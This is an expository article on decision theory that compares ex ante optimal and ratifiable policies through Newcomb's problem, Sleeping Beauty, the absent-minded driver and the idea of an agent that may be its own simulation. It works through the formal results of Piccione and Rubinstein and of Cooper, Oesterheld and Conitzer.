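# Ratifiable and ex ante optimal policies when an agent may be a simulation of itself

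## Two ways to judge a policy, and the thought that one may be simulated

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure of the outcomes. Much of it compares single acts, but some problems are easier to handle in terms of a policy, which is a probability distribution over the available actions. "Take the bus" is a policy, and so is "take the bus with probability 0.7 and otherwise walk", which is called mixed because it gives more than one action positive probability.

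An agent can judge a policy before it knows its situation, by asking how well things would go overall if it followed that policy. It can also judge the policy when it acts, by asking whether any available action would do better, given that it expects to follow the policy. If none would, the policy is ratifiable.

Usually the two judgements agree, but they can differ when the behaviour of something else in the world, such as a predictor or a twin, correlates with the agent's. The problem becomes more complicated if the agent cannot tell whether it is the real decision maker or a simulation run to predict the real one. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, built a general framework for such problems and asked when the right beliefs about one's own place in them make the two judgements agree again.

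### Newcomb's problem

The standard case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent sees two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-box") or both ("two-box"). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left that box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all this.

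| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) judges an act by the outcomes an agent should expect on learning that it will perform that act. Learning that it will one-box gives the agent excellent evidence that the million is there. If the predictor never errs, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000, so EDT recommends one-boxing.

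Causal decision theory (CDT) judges an act by what it would cause, holding fixed whatever the act cannot affect. The predictor has already acted, so the contents of the box are fixed. Let *x* be the agent's credence that the million is there. One-boxing is then worth 1,000,000*x* and two-boxing 1,000,000*x* + 1,000. CDT recommends two-boxing because it is worth $1,000 more whatever *x* is.

Paul Weirich's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Causal Decision Theory*, describes the contrast as one between auspicious acts, which are good news, and efficacious acts, which bring good things about. The same contrast appears in a Prisoner's Dilemma between psychological twins. Each of two isolated players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but each knows that the other thinks exactly as they do. Cooperating is good news because it indicates that the twin will probably cooperate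 too, but it doesn't cause the twin to cooperate.

The main argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers end up richer. Causal decision theorists answer that Newcomb's problem is an odd case that rewards irrationality. Some of them concede that a rational person who expected to face the problem would cultivate a disposition to one-box, but insist that two-boxing is still the rational act once the boxes are in front of them. They thereby more or less accept that the disposition and the act can be evaluated separately.

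### Judging a policy from outside

In Newcomb's problem a policy is a single number, the probability *p* of one-boxing. Suppose the predictor can foresee the agent's odds but not how the agent's coin will land, so that it fills the opaque box with the same probability *p*, independently of the actual choice. Aaronson, in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, a blog post of November 2005, worked out what the policy is then worth. With probability *p*² the agent one-boxes and finds the million. With probability *p*(1 − *p*) it two-boxes and finds $1,001,000 in all, and with probability (1 − *p*)² it two-boxes and gets only the $1,000. The remaining combination pays nothing. The sum simplifies:

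1,000,000*p*² + 1,001,000*p*(1 − *p*) + 1,000(1 − *p*)² = 1,000,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*)

This rises steadily with *p*, so the best policy is to one-box for certain, and randomising offers no way round the dilemma.

The quantity in that calculation is the policy's ex ante expected utility: the expected utility of following the policy, computed before the agent learns its situation and counting everything that varies with the policy. Write *h* for a history, meaning one complete way in which the problem could run from start to finish, and *u*(*h*) for the agent's utility at the end of it. For a policy π,

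EU(π) = Σ P(*h* | π) · *u*(*h*), summing over all histories *h*.

An ex ante optimal policy is one for which no other policy has a higher value of EU.

This is an evidential notion, since it conditions on the policy regardless of how the policy and the rest of the world came to be linked. Cooper and colleagues point out that a causal version could give a different answer. If the predictor reads the agent's genes at birth, for example, an adult who commits in advance to one-boxing changes neither the genes nor the prediction, so a causal theorist would still advise that adult to commit to two-boxing. Causal reasoning would favour one-boxing only if we moved the vantage point back before birth and imagined the agent choosing its own genes. The evidential definition doesn't require us to choose a vantage point.

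### Ratifiable policies

Richard Jeffrey introduced ratifiability in the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*. His evidential theory recommended one-boxing, which he had come to regard as a mistake. According to Skyrms's *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (1990), Jeffrey wanted to rule out such mistakes within the evidential framework by requiring agents to choose only acts that are optimal if chosen. In Jeffrey's words, one should choose for "the person you expect to be when you will have chosen".

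Jeffrey gave no formal definition. William Harper supplied the one that later authors use, and Halpern (2018), in *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*, states it compactly. An act *a* is ratifiable if, for every alternative *b*,

Σ P(*s* | *a*) · *u*(*a*, *s*) ≥ Σ P(*s* | *a*) · *u*(*b*, *s*), summing over the states *s* of the world.

The probabilities on both sides are conditional on the agent performing *a*, and only the payoffs on the right are those of *b*. So the agent updates on what its choice reveals about the world, then asks whether, given that information, it would rather have done something else.

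One-boxing in Newcomb's problem fails this test, because an agent who expects to one-box is confident that the million is in the box, and two-boxing would then yield $1,001,000. Two-boxing passes, because an agent who expects to two-box is confident that the box is empty and would get nothing by one-boxing. Mixed policies also fail, because at any *p* the contents of the box are already fixed and two-boxing pays $1,000 more.

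For policies, the condition is that every action with positive probability must have the highest causal expected utility, given that the agent expects to follow the policy. Some notation makes this exact. Let a position be a point in the problem at which an action has to come from somewhere, and let P(*s* | π) be the agent's credence that it is at position *s* when it expects to follow π. Let V(*a*, *s*, π) be the expected utility if *a* happens at *s* while everything at other positions goes on according to π. Then

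CEU(*a* | π) = Σ P(*s* | π) · V(*a*, *s*, π), summing over positions *s*,

and π is ratifiable if CEU(*a* | π) = max CEU(*b* | π), the maximum running over all available actions *b*, for each *a* with π(*a*) > 0. The agent varies one action at one position. It does not get to suppose that its actions elsewhere would change too, even if its doing *a* here would be evidence that they do.

It follows that a mixed policy can be ratifiable only if the agent is indifferent between the actions it mixes. An example from Halpern shows this. A predictor puts $1,000 in a red box or a blue one, always in the box it expects the agent not to choose. An agent who expects to choose red would rather choose blue, and vice versa, so neither pure policy is ratifiable. Suppose the agent chooses red with probability *r*, and the money is in the blue box with the same probability. Choosing red is then worth 1,000(1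 − *r*) and choosing blue 1,000*r*. These are equal only at *r* = ½, so that is the only ratifiable policy. From outside, the policy is worth 2,000*r*(1 − *r*), which is also highest at ½, at $500. The two judgements agree here, unlike in Newcomb's problem.

A ratifiable policy is a best response to the agent's own expectation of following it. This resembles a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, so nobody who expects the equilibrium has a reason to leave it. Skyrms describes ratifiability as an equilibrium concept for a single decision maker. He also shows that if several players share the same probabilities, know that they will all maximise expected utility, and already know what everyone will do, their ratifiable acts form a Nash equilibrium.

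Like an equilibrium, a ratifiable policy can be a poor one. Schwarz's *Back to ratificationism?* illustrates an objection of Skyrms's with a black box and a white box. If the predictor foresaw that the agent would open the black box, it put $2 there and a million in the white one. If it foresaw the white box, it put $1 there and $1,000 in the black one. The agent may also open neither and receive one cent, and if the predictor foresaw that, it left both boxes empty. Opening neither is ratifiable, since an agent who expects to do it expects empty boxes. It is the only ratifiable pure policy, yet anyone who opens a box is sure of at least a dollar. If mixed policies are allowed, there is a second ratifiable policy, which opens the white box about 99.9 per cent of the time and the black box otherwise. It is worth roughly $999, assuming the predictor foresees the odds but not which box the agent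 ends up opening. Ratifiability alone is therefore weak advice. Halpern doubts that agents should always insist on it, and some problems have no ratifiable choice at all. It works better as a check that a policy already known to be good would still seem right to an agent who expects to follow it.

### Self-locating beliefs

The formula for causal expected utility contains credences about positions, but we have not yet explained how to assign them. Most discussion of that question centers on an example from Elga (2000), *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*. Researchers put Sleeping Beauty to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. On heads they wake her once, on Monday. On tails they wake her twice, on Monday and Tuesday. After each waking, a drug makes her forget it. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? One answer is ½, because she already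 knew she would wake and has learned nothing new. The other is ⅓, because over many repetitions about a third of all wakings would follow heads. Elga argues for ⅓. If Beauty learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to think it was Monday rather than Tuesday, so those two wakings deserve equal credence. If she learned instead that it was Monday, her credence in heads should be ½, since the researchers could just as well toss the coin that evening. Monday-with-heads and Monday-with-tails therefore also deserve equal credence, and since the three credences sum to one, each is ⅓.

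Generalised thirding (GT) extends this answer to any problem with several positions. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, proposed the rule under the name "consistency"; philosophers often know it as the self-indication assumption. Write #(*s*) for the number of times position *s* occurs in a history. Then

P_GT(*s* | π) = E[#(*s*) | π] / Σ E[#(*s*′) | π], summing over all positions *s*′.

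An agent's credence in a position is that position's share of the expected number of agent-positions. In Sleeping Beauty, each of the three possible wakings occurs with probability ½, so the expected total is 1½ and each waking gets credence ⅓. Beauty has nothing to decide, so her credences do not depend on a policy. In general, an agent's credences do depend on its policy, because an action can end the problem early or lead to another position. How the agent expects to act therefore affects where it thinks it is.

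### The chooser as the prediction

Aaronson argued that an agent facing Newcomb's boxes should be unsure whether it is the original chooser or the predictor's copy. He defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. A chooser can base its decision on anything. For example, it could recall a summer camp, count the letters in the names that come to mind, and one-box if the number is odd. A predictor that never fails must therefore be able to follow these memories as well as the final choice, which by Aaronson's definition makes it another copy of the chooser. The agent can't rule out being the copy by pinching itself, because the copy does the same. If it is the copy, its choice causes the predictor to fill the opaque box or leave it empty. A causal decision theorist might therefore one-box without believing in backward causation.

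Commenters on the post raised three objections. Predicting one choice between two options might require modelling only a small part of a brain. If Aaronson's argument became famous, a predictor could check whether the chooser had read it and agreed. And real people, with limited powers of thought, may be unable to base a choice on just anything. Aaronson replied that, under the definition, whatever can predict you counts as a complete emulation of you. This reply is consistent, but it settles the matter by definition. If a questionnaire could predict an agent's choice, it is reasonable to doubt that the agent should wonder whether it is the questionnaire.

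Others arrived at the same idea. FQXi's *Outside the Box*, an article from a foundation that funds physics research, credits the statistician Radford Neal with reaching it independently in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006). Cooper and colleagues also cite Jessica Taylor's 2016 work, and they offer a reason for the idea that doesn't require a literal simulation. Perhaps whether an agent should identify with something depends only on how that thing behaves or functions. If so, an agent who is sure that the prediction will match its action should treat the prediction as an exact copy of itself, however the predictor arrived at it.

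The arithmetic depends on two features of the proposal. First, the simulated agent has to care about the money the real agent takes home, not about what happens inside the simulation, an assumption Aaronson makes explicit. Second, the agent influences only one thing at a time. Its action determines the prediction if it is the simulation, and which boxes are taken if it is the real agent. In theories such as functional decision theory, by contrast, a single decision in some sense determines both the prediction and the physical act.

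### Dependants

Predictors differ in how closely they track the agent, as do twins and other look-alikes. Cooper and colleagues cover all of these with the term dependant, which means a part of the world whose policy varies with the agent's policy. Each dependant *j* has a dependence function F_*j*, which takes the agent's policy π and returns the dependant's policy F_*j*(π). Every position in a decision problem belongs to some dependant. The agent first settles on π, which fixes the policies of all the dependants. At the opening position, the dependant it belongs to draws an action from its policy. The world then moves to the next position, where another draw follows, and this continues until the problem ends and the agent receives its utility. Given the policies, all draws are independent.

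The agent's own body is also a dependant, usually with the identity function, F(π) = π. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor there are two dependants, the predictor and the body, and both have the identity function: if the agent's probability of one-boxing is *p*, the predictor fills the box with probability *p*. A dependant with the identity function is in effect a copy of the agent. Now suppose that the predictor samples the agent's choice but misreads it one time in ten. It fills the box with probability

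F(*p*) = 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.1 + 0.8*p*.

The ex ante expected utility of the policy becomes 1,000,000(0.1 + 0.8*p*) + 1,000(1 − *p*), or 101,000 + 799,000*p*. One-boxing for certain is still best, with an expected payoff of $900,000. The function describes how the dependant's policy varies with the agent's, whether because of a simulation, shared genes or a similar upbringing.

An agent inside such a problem needs credences about which dependant's position it occupies. Cooper and colleagues require that these credences not depend on the utilities. Otherwise, one could choose beliefs separately for each problem to justify the desired policy, and the exercise would explain nothing.

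In Newcomb's problem, the two judgements conflict for an agent certain of being the real chooser, because one-boxing is ex ante optimal but two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy. The causal calculation is different for an agent who may be the simulation. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that when every dependant is an exact copy and the agent has GT credences, an ex ante optimal policy is always ratifiable, essentially because no small shift away from it can raise ex ante expected utility. But a predictor who misreads one choice in ten is not an exact copy, and neither is a twin who is more indecisive than the agent. In such cases the agent also needs beliefs about what its action would cause if it were the dependant. Cooper and colleagues prove that suitable beliefs of this kind make every ex ante optimal policy ratifiable whenever the dependence functions are differentiable, meaning that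 they have no jumps or kinks. This covers both the careless predictor and the indecisive twin. The result can fail if the agent forms these beliefs in other ways, or if a dependence function has jumps.

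## The absent-minded driver: when the best policy is ratifiable

The theorem about exact copies comes from a paper on forgetfulness. Piccione and Rubinstein illustrated their argument with a driver planning his way home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads into a disastrous area, for a payoff of 0, and the second leads home, for a payoff of 4. If he passes both, he can't turn back and spends the night at a motel, for a payoff of 1. The driver is absent-minded, and he knows that when he comes to an exit, he won't remember whether he has already passed one.

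The absent-minded driver is in much the same situation as an agent who may be a simulation, although nobody predicts or simulates him. One policy determines his action at both exits, so the driver at the first exit and the driver at the second are exact copies, and neither knows which of the two he is.

### Planning in the bar

A driver who always exits gets 0, and one who always continues gets 1. To reach home he would have to continue at the first exit and leave at the second, and no pure policy can do that because he can't tell them apart. A coin can. Suppose he continues with probability *p* at each exit, tossing afresh each time. He then takes the first exit with probability 1 − *p*, the second with probability *p*(1 − *p*), and ends up at the motel with probability *p*². The policy is worth

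EU(*p*) = 0·(1 − *p*) + 4*p*(1 − *p*) + 1·*p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

The slope of this function is 4 − 6*p*, which is zero at *p* = 2/3. So the ex ante optimal policy is to continue with probability 2/3, which gives him an expected payoff of 4/3. Deciding by a fair coin flip would give him 5/4.

The driver has to toss separately at each intersection. If he tossed once in the bar and stuck to the result all night, he would get either 0 or 1, so his average could not exceed 1. Randomising helps here only because the same situation can arise twice on one trip. In a problem where that never happens, expected utility is linear in each probability the agent chooses, so some pure policy does at least as well as any mixed one.

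### The same plan at an exit

Suppose the driver is at an exit and expects to follow his plan. He is certain to reach the first exit and has a 2/3 chance of reaching the second, so he meets 5/3 exits on average. Under generalised thirding (GT), his credence is 1 ÷ (5/3) = 3/5 that he is at the first exit and (2/3) ÷ (5/3) = 2/5 that he is at the second.

He compares the two actions assuming he will follow the plan at the other exit. If he is at the first exit and continues, he arrives at the second, where following the plan gives an expected payoff of 4·1/3 + 1·2/3 = 2.

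| Action now | If this is the first exit (3/5) | If this is the second exit (2/5) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | 0 | 4 | 8/5 |
| Continue | 2 | 1 | 8/5 |

The two actions are equally good, so the plan is ratifiable.

It is also the only ratifiable policy. If he expects to continue with some other probability *p*, his credences are 1/(1 + *p*) and *p*/(1 + *p*). Exiting is then worth 4*p*/(1 + *p*) and continuing (4 − 2*p*)/(1 + *p*), a difference of

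(4 − 6*p*)/(1 + *p*)

in favour of continuing. The numerator is the slope of the function he maximised in the bar. Below 2/3 he would rather continue and above 2/3 he would rather exit. A driver who had no coin and planned always to continue would thus want to exit, which he would value at 2, while one who planned always to exit would want to continue. If only pure policies are available, then, the better of the two is not ratifiable and neither is the other.

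The value of 8/5 looks odd, since the driver valued the same plan at 4/3 in the bar and already knew that he would come to an exit. *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) reports Grove and Halpern's argument that he would refuse 4/3 to abandon the trip at an exit, although he would have thought it a fair price in the bar. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) explains a similar change with an example in which nobody controls the car. It leaves the road with probability ½ at each of two intersections, and a passenger who can't tell them apart may buy a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both. At the start the chance of that is ¼, and a ticket loses $5 on average. At an intersection the passenger's credence is ⅓, and a ticket gains $3.33 on average. Both figures are right, and a passenger who buys at every intersection earns $5 per trip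 on average, because she holds two tickets on the trips that get past the first one. GT credences give the price of a bet offered at every visit, so they count the longer trips twice. This raises the driver's value from 4/3 to 8/5 but doesn't affect which action he should take.

### Changing one action or the whole policy

The apparent paradox arises when the driver reconsiders more than his present action. Suppose that he has credences of 3/5 and 2/5, as before, and that he now chooses a new probability *q* of continuing, for this exit and any later one. If he is at the first exit, the new policy is worth 4*q* − 3*q*², just as in the bar. At the second it is worth 4(1 − *q*) + *q* = 4 − 3*q*. Overall he expects

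3/5·(4*q* − 3*q*²) + 2/5·(4 − 3*q*) = 8/5 + 6/5·*q* − 9/5·*q*²,

which is highest at *q* = 1/3. As Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, calculated, the new policy seems to be worth 9/5, against 8/5 for keeping to the plan. The driver's preferences have not changed, and nothing has happened that he did not foresee, yet he wants to abandon the best plan he could make.

The driver would want to change the revised policy too. If he expects to continue with probability 1/3, his credence that he is at the first exit rises to 3/4, and the best policy is then to continue with probability 1/2. In general, a driver with credence α in the first exit prefers *q* = (7α − 3)/(6α), if that is not negative. Since α equals 1/(1 + *p*) when he expects to follow *p*, the only policy he would not want to change is *p* = 4/9. At the bar, the expected value of this self-consistent policy is 4·4/9 − 3·16/81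 = 32/27, or about 1.19, which is less than the 4/3 he could have had.

The error is easier to see if we separate the effects of continuing slightly more often. At the first exit the driver gains 4 − 3*p*, the value of arriving at the second exit instead of the disastrous area. At the second he loses 3, by going to the motel instead of home, but he gets there only with probability *p*. In the bar he adds these up:

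(4 − 3*p*) − 3*p* = 4 − 6*p*.

A driver who varies only his present action adds up the same two terms, because his credences in the two exits are in the ratio 1 to *p*. A driver who varies his whole policy counts the second loss twice, once as a later consequence in case he is at the first exit and again as an immediate consequence in case he is at the second:

(4 − 3*p*) − 3*p* − 3*p* = 4 − 9*p*.

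This is zero at 4/9. GT already accounts for the driver acting at two places by giving each place its own share of credence. If he also lets one choice govern both places, he counts this twice. The distinction matters again when a simulated agent's choice counts as its whole policy.

The driver can also avoid the double count by keeping the whole-policy comparison and changing his beliefs. Every possible trip reaches at least one exit, so a halfer can say that reaching an exit gives the driver no information about which trip he is on. His probabilities for complete trips then stay as they were in the bar, any policy *q* is still worth 4*q* − 3*q*², and 2/3 is still best. Schwarz concluded that halfers face no paradox. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) describes the general form of this belief rule, generalised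 double halving, and pairs it with EDT, which treats the present choice as evidence of the same choice at every indistinguishable position. Ex ante optimal policies are ratifiable under this pairing too.

The other two combinations don't support the driver's optimal plan. An evidential reasoner with GT credences would evaluate *q* at (8*q* − 6*q*²)/(1 + *q*), which is highest at about 0.53 rather than at the optimal 2/3. A causal reasoner who follows the halfer rule and expects to follow the plan gives the first exit a credence of 2/3. Continuing is then worth 2/3·2 + 1/3·1 = 5/3 and exiting 4/3, so the plan is not ratifiable. The driver's case therefore shows which belief rule fits each way of evaluating a deviation, but not whether thirding or halving is right.

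### The general result for exact copies

The link between the driver's comparison at an exit and the slope of his expected utility holds in every problem where all the dependants are exact copies of the agent. Take a policy π and shift it slightly towards a single action *a*, so that the agent plays *a* with a small probability ε and otherwise follows π. The rate at which ex ante expected utility changes is

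D(*a*, π) = lim [EU((1 − ε)π + ε*a*) − EU(π)] / ε, as ε shrinks to zero.

A policy π meets the derivative condition if D(*a*, π) ≤ 0 for every action *a*. When all dependence functions are the identity, a policy is ratifiable under CDT with GT credences exactly when it meets this condition. Cooper and colleagues state this theorem, which Oesterheld and Conitzer derived in 2022 from Piccione and Rubinstein's proof.

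To see why, suppose the agent carries out the shifted policy by following π but, each time it acts, replacing its action with *a* with probability ε. Most runs contain no replacement, some contain one, and the chance of two or more is of order ε², which becomes negligible next to ε as ε shrinks. To first order, then, a small change of policy at all positions has the same effect as a single deviation at one position with the agent following π everywhere else, which is the kind of deviation CDT considers.

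It remains to add up the deviations. Position *s* occurs E[#(*s*) | π] times on average, so it contributes that many chances for a replacement. Each replacement at *s* changes expected utility by V(*a*, *s*, π) − V(π, *s*, π), where V(π, *s*, π) is the average value at *s* of the actions that π prescribes. Hence

D(*a*, π) = Σ E[#(*s*) | π] · [V(*a*, *s*, π) − V(π, *s*, π)], summing over positions *s*.

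GT credences are these same expected numbers divided by their total, N(π). The sum is therefore N(π) times the agent's expected gain from deviating to *a*:

D(*a*, π) = N(π) · [CEU(*a* | π) − CEU(π | π)],

where CEU(π | π) is the average causal expected utility of the actions in π. Since N(π) is positive, the two sides always have the same sign. An agent inside the problem wants to switch to *a* exactly when a planner outside it would want to make *a* slightly more likely.

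We can check this with the driver's fair coin. At *p* = ½, he meets 3/2 exits on average. When he is at an exit, his credence is 2/3 that it is the first and 1/3 that it is the second. Continuing then has an expected payoff of 2 and exiting has 4/3, so the policy averages 5/3 and continuing would gain him 1/3 more. Multiplying this gain by the average of 3/2 exits gives ½. The calculation in the bar gives the same result. Shifting the policy towards continuing raises *p* at the rate 1 − *p* = ½, and the slope of EU at that point is 4 − 3 = 1, so EU rises at the rate ½.

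This is why every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable. If some shift had a positive rate of change, a small enough shift in that direction would produce a better policy. The converse is false, since a policy can meet the derivative condition without being optimal.

The proof extends to agents that face more than one kind of situation. Tewolde and colleagues prove this for agents who can distinguish some positions but not others, and who choose a separate probability distribution for each group they can't tell apart. In Jessica Taylor's 2016 version, the agent receives an observation at each step and bases its action on that observation alone, with no memory of earlier ones. Taylor makes one action slightly more likely and another slightly less likely after a given observation, then adds up the effects over every step at which that observation occurs. If the agent would prefer the first action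 to the second on seeing that observation, the change raises expected utility from the start. So a globally optimal policy must also be locally optimal in this sense. Newcomb's problem fits the model if the predictor runs a copy of the agent. Taylor left open how to treat problems that don't divide so cleanly into an agent and its surroundings, such as those in which the agent simulates the predictor.

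Tewolde and colleagues interpret the result as connecting the two decision theories. Under EDT, an agent considers changing its action at every indistinguishable position. When the change makes an action only slightly more likely, the causal comparison captures its dominant effect. This agreement holds only for small changes. At an exit, the driver who expects to follow his plan values exiting at 8/5, but a policy of always exiting is worth nothing. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024), which extends the theory to several players, contains a similar warning against treating causal utilities as the value of policies far from the current one.

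The theorem also matters for computation, because finding an ex ante optimal policy is NP-hard in general, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. No small change to a ratifiable policy raises expected utility, so a program can look for one by repeatedly adjusting a policy in the direction that does. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) takes this approach. It defines an equilibrium as a policy from which the player would not gain by deviating "just this one time", and notes that such equilibria are the first-order optima of the planning problem.

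### The dispute of 1997

Piccione and Rubinstein credited conversations with Robert Aumann and Roger Myerson for help with the one-action test and their theorem about it. But they doubted that this test was the only reasonable one, and they still called the example a paradox. *Games and Economic Behavior* published the paper in 1997 with several replies.

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) accepted that the driver's considerations at an exit differ from those in the bar, but denied that this was inconsistent. They argued that a driver at one exit can determine his action only there, and that he will reason the same way at both exits. He should therefore choose the best action at his current exit while holding fixed what he does at the other, and the two actions should match. Continuing with probability 2/3 is the only policy that meets both requirements. The driver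 can coordinate his actions at the two exits only while he is still in the bar.

Gilboa, in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, reached the same answer by describing the problem differently. He argued that a well-formed decision problem never places two indistinguishable choices by one agent on the same path. He therefore modelled the driver as two agents, each equally likely to come first and each taking the other's behaviour as given. In the only equilibrium where they behave alike, both continue with probability 2/3. Lipman (1997), in *More Absentmindedness*, observed that this is essentially Aumann, Hart and Perry's argument, but denied that there is one true way to model what an agent with imperfect recall perceives. Piccione and Rubinstein objected that Gilboa's game also has an equilibrium in which one agent always exits and the other always continues, with an expected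 payoff of 2, which no policy of the real driver can achieve.

A case without absent-mindedness makes the one-action view more persuasive. Battigalli's *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall* (1997) considers a player who sees whether a random move went left or right and can then stop, for 2, or go on. If she goes on, she forgets the move and has to guess it. A correct guess pays 5 after left and 6 after right, and a wrong one pays nothing. If both moves are equally likely, her best plan is to stop after left, go on after right, and then guess "right", for an average of 4. If she sees left, she can't get 5 by going on and planning to guess "left", because her later self will remember only the original plan, infer that the move was right, and guess wrong. Battigalli argued that a plan also coordinates what the player expects at different moments, so she can't privately revise a later part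 of it. Piccione and Rubinstein agreed that this suits a team whose members can't communicate fully, but replied that someone may be able to pass on an order without the information behind it. For example, an officer who can't describe the enemy's position to the artillery may still be able to tell it to fire.

Aumann, Hart and Perry had treated control over later exits as a kind of wizardry. In a more general reply, Piccione and Rubinstein asked what equally mysterious process would lead a driver to regard his present choice as a one-off that is no evidence about what he will do in identical circumstances later. They did not claim to have a better solution, and described themselves as "still confused". An online post also called *The Absent Minded Driver* asks why Aumann, Hart and Perry wanted a separate criterion for choices at an exit, when the driver could recall or recompute the plan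 he made in the bar and carry it out.

The objection about evidence counts against the view that CDT is the only way to reason at an exit, but it doesn't support exiting with probability 5/9. A driver who treats his present choice as evidence about the other exit should compare whole policies, and with halfer credences he still arrives at continuing with probability 2/3. He gets an exit probability of 5/9 only if he combines whole-policy choice with GT credences and holds those credences fixed while he compares policies.

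Piccione and Rubinstein also proposed a test in which the driver does control the future. At each exit, a program computes his policy, and he can type Y to carry out the result or N to replace the program with one that continues with some stated probability from then on. Suppose the original program continues with probability 2/3 and the replacement with probability 1/3. A driver who expects always to type Y values Y at 8/5 and N at 9/5, so he would rather type N. Piccione and Rubinstein took this as a sign that the plan can fail a reasonable test of rationality, though they added that the 5/9 policy fails other tests.

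But the keyboard gives the driver an action that he did not have before, and the general result applies to the enlarged problem. Let *n* be the probability that he types N at each prompt. Typing N at the first exit leaves him with a policy worth 1. Typing it at the second is worth 3, against 2 for typing Y. From the bar, the whole arrangement is worth

*n* + (1 − *n*) · 2/3 · (2 + *n*) = 4/3 + *n*/3 − 2*n*²/3,

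which is highest at *n* = ¼, where it is worth 11/8. A planner who knew about the prompt would therefore not always type Y either. At *n* = ¼ the GT credences are 2/3 for the first exit and 1/3 for the second, and typing Y and typing N are both worth 5/3. The new optimum is ratifiable, as the theorem requires.

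## Newcomb's problem with a predictor that simulates

The driver's calculation carries over to Newcomb's problem when the predictor works by simulating the agent. Suppose that the predictor runs one simulation and follows it without error. There are then two positions, and each occurs exactly once whatever the agent does, so GT gives each a credence of ½. If the agent is the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to fill the opaque box, which gains the real agent $1,000,000. If the agent is real, one-boxing gives up $1,000. Cooper and colleagues combine the two:

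½ · 1,000,000 − ½ · 1,000 = 499,500

CDT therefore favours one-boxing by $499,500 when the agent has credence ½ in being the simulation. The margin is the same whatever choice the agent expects at the other position, so one-boxing for certain is the only ratifiable policy, and it is also ex ante optimal. CDT favours one-boxing at any credence above 1/1001.

From outside, one-boxing is worth $999,000 more than two-boxing, twice the causal margin. Neal (2026) explains in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that the difference arises because two agents face the choice. Each contributes an expected $499,500 by one-boxing.

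### A predictor who is right three times in four

Cooper and colleagues also model a less reliable predictor that tosses a fair coin. On heads, it fills the opaque box with probability one half. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulated agent one-boxes. Its predictions are right 75 per cent of the time overall. The ex ante expected payoff is $750,000 for one-boxing and $251,000 for two-boxing.

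An agent facing the boxes could be the real agent after heads, the real agent after tails, or the simulation after tails. Each position occurs with probability ½, so GT gives each a credence of ⅓. A halfer does not treat facing the boxes as evidence about the coin, so they keep a credence of ½ in tails and divide it equally between being the real agent and being the simulation, which gives each ¼.

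With the usual prizes both agents one-box, by margins of about $332,667 and $249,250. But suppose the opaque box can hold only $2,500, while the clear one still holds $1,000. One-boxing is now worth ¾ · 2,500 = $1,875 ex ante, and two-boxing ¼ · 2,500 + 1,000 = $1,625. The causal advantage of one-boxing is

with GT: ⅓ · 2,500 − ⅔ · 1,000 ≈ 167

with halfing: ¼ · 2,500 − ¾ · 1,000 = −125

The thirder takes one box, as the ex ante calculation recommends. The halfer takes both and ends up $250 poorer on average.

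The real agent chooses in every run and the simulation in only half of them, so there are two real choices for every simulated one. GT credences match this ratio, but the halfer goes wrong by having credences of three to one. One-boxing is ex ante optimal whenever the opaque prize is more than twice the clear one, but a causal halfer one-boxes only if it is more than three times the clear one. With a clear prize of $1,000, the halfer's choice therefore differs from the ex ante optimal one only when the opaque prize is between $2,000 and $3,000.

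The halfer's choice also depends on a detail that ought not to matter. Suppose the predictor always simulates the agent, but the result is randomly reversed one time in four. The accuracy is still 75 per cent, and each policy is worth the same as before. Every run now has two positions, so thirders and halfers both have a credence of ½ in being the simulation. One-boxing in the simulation raises the chance of the $2,500 from ¼ to ¾, which is worth $1,250, so the overall advantage of one-boxing is ½ · 1,250 − ½ · 1,000 = $125, and the halfer now one-boxes too. GT leads to one-boxing under both descriptions. More generally, Cooper and colleagues prove that if sampled actions can reproduce the way a predictor depends on the agent, every such model of the predictor gives the same set of ratifiable policies under GT.

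Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, proved a related result for additive games, in which the total payoff is the sum of contributions from separate decisions. In these games, a thirder who follows CDT always maximises the ex ante expected payout, but a halfer who follows CDT sometimes doesn't. Conitzer did not think this necessarily settled which credence is right, because a strange choice can have causes other than a mistaken belief. The $2,500 case supports this, because a halfer who follows EDT would compare $1,875 with $1,625 and take one box.

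Neal argues for thirding without relying on payoffs. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, a sailor with a lover in each of two ports tosses a coin to decide how many children to have. On tails he has one in each port, and on heads he has only one, in whichever port a guidebook lists first. You are his child and have never seen the guidebook. Your mother was certain to have you on tails but had only an even chance of having you on heads, so the probability that you are an only child is ⅓. A halfer can object that the child might never have existed, whereas Beauty was going to wake in any case. Neal replies that no two wakings are quite alike. If Beauty wakes twice, she is about twice as likely to have, at some point, exactly her present experiences, down to the movements of a fly on the wall.

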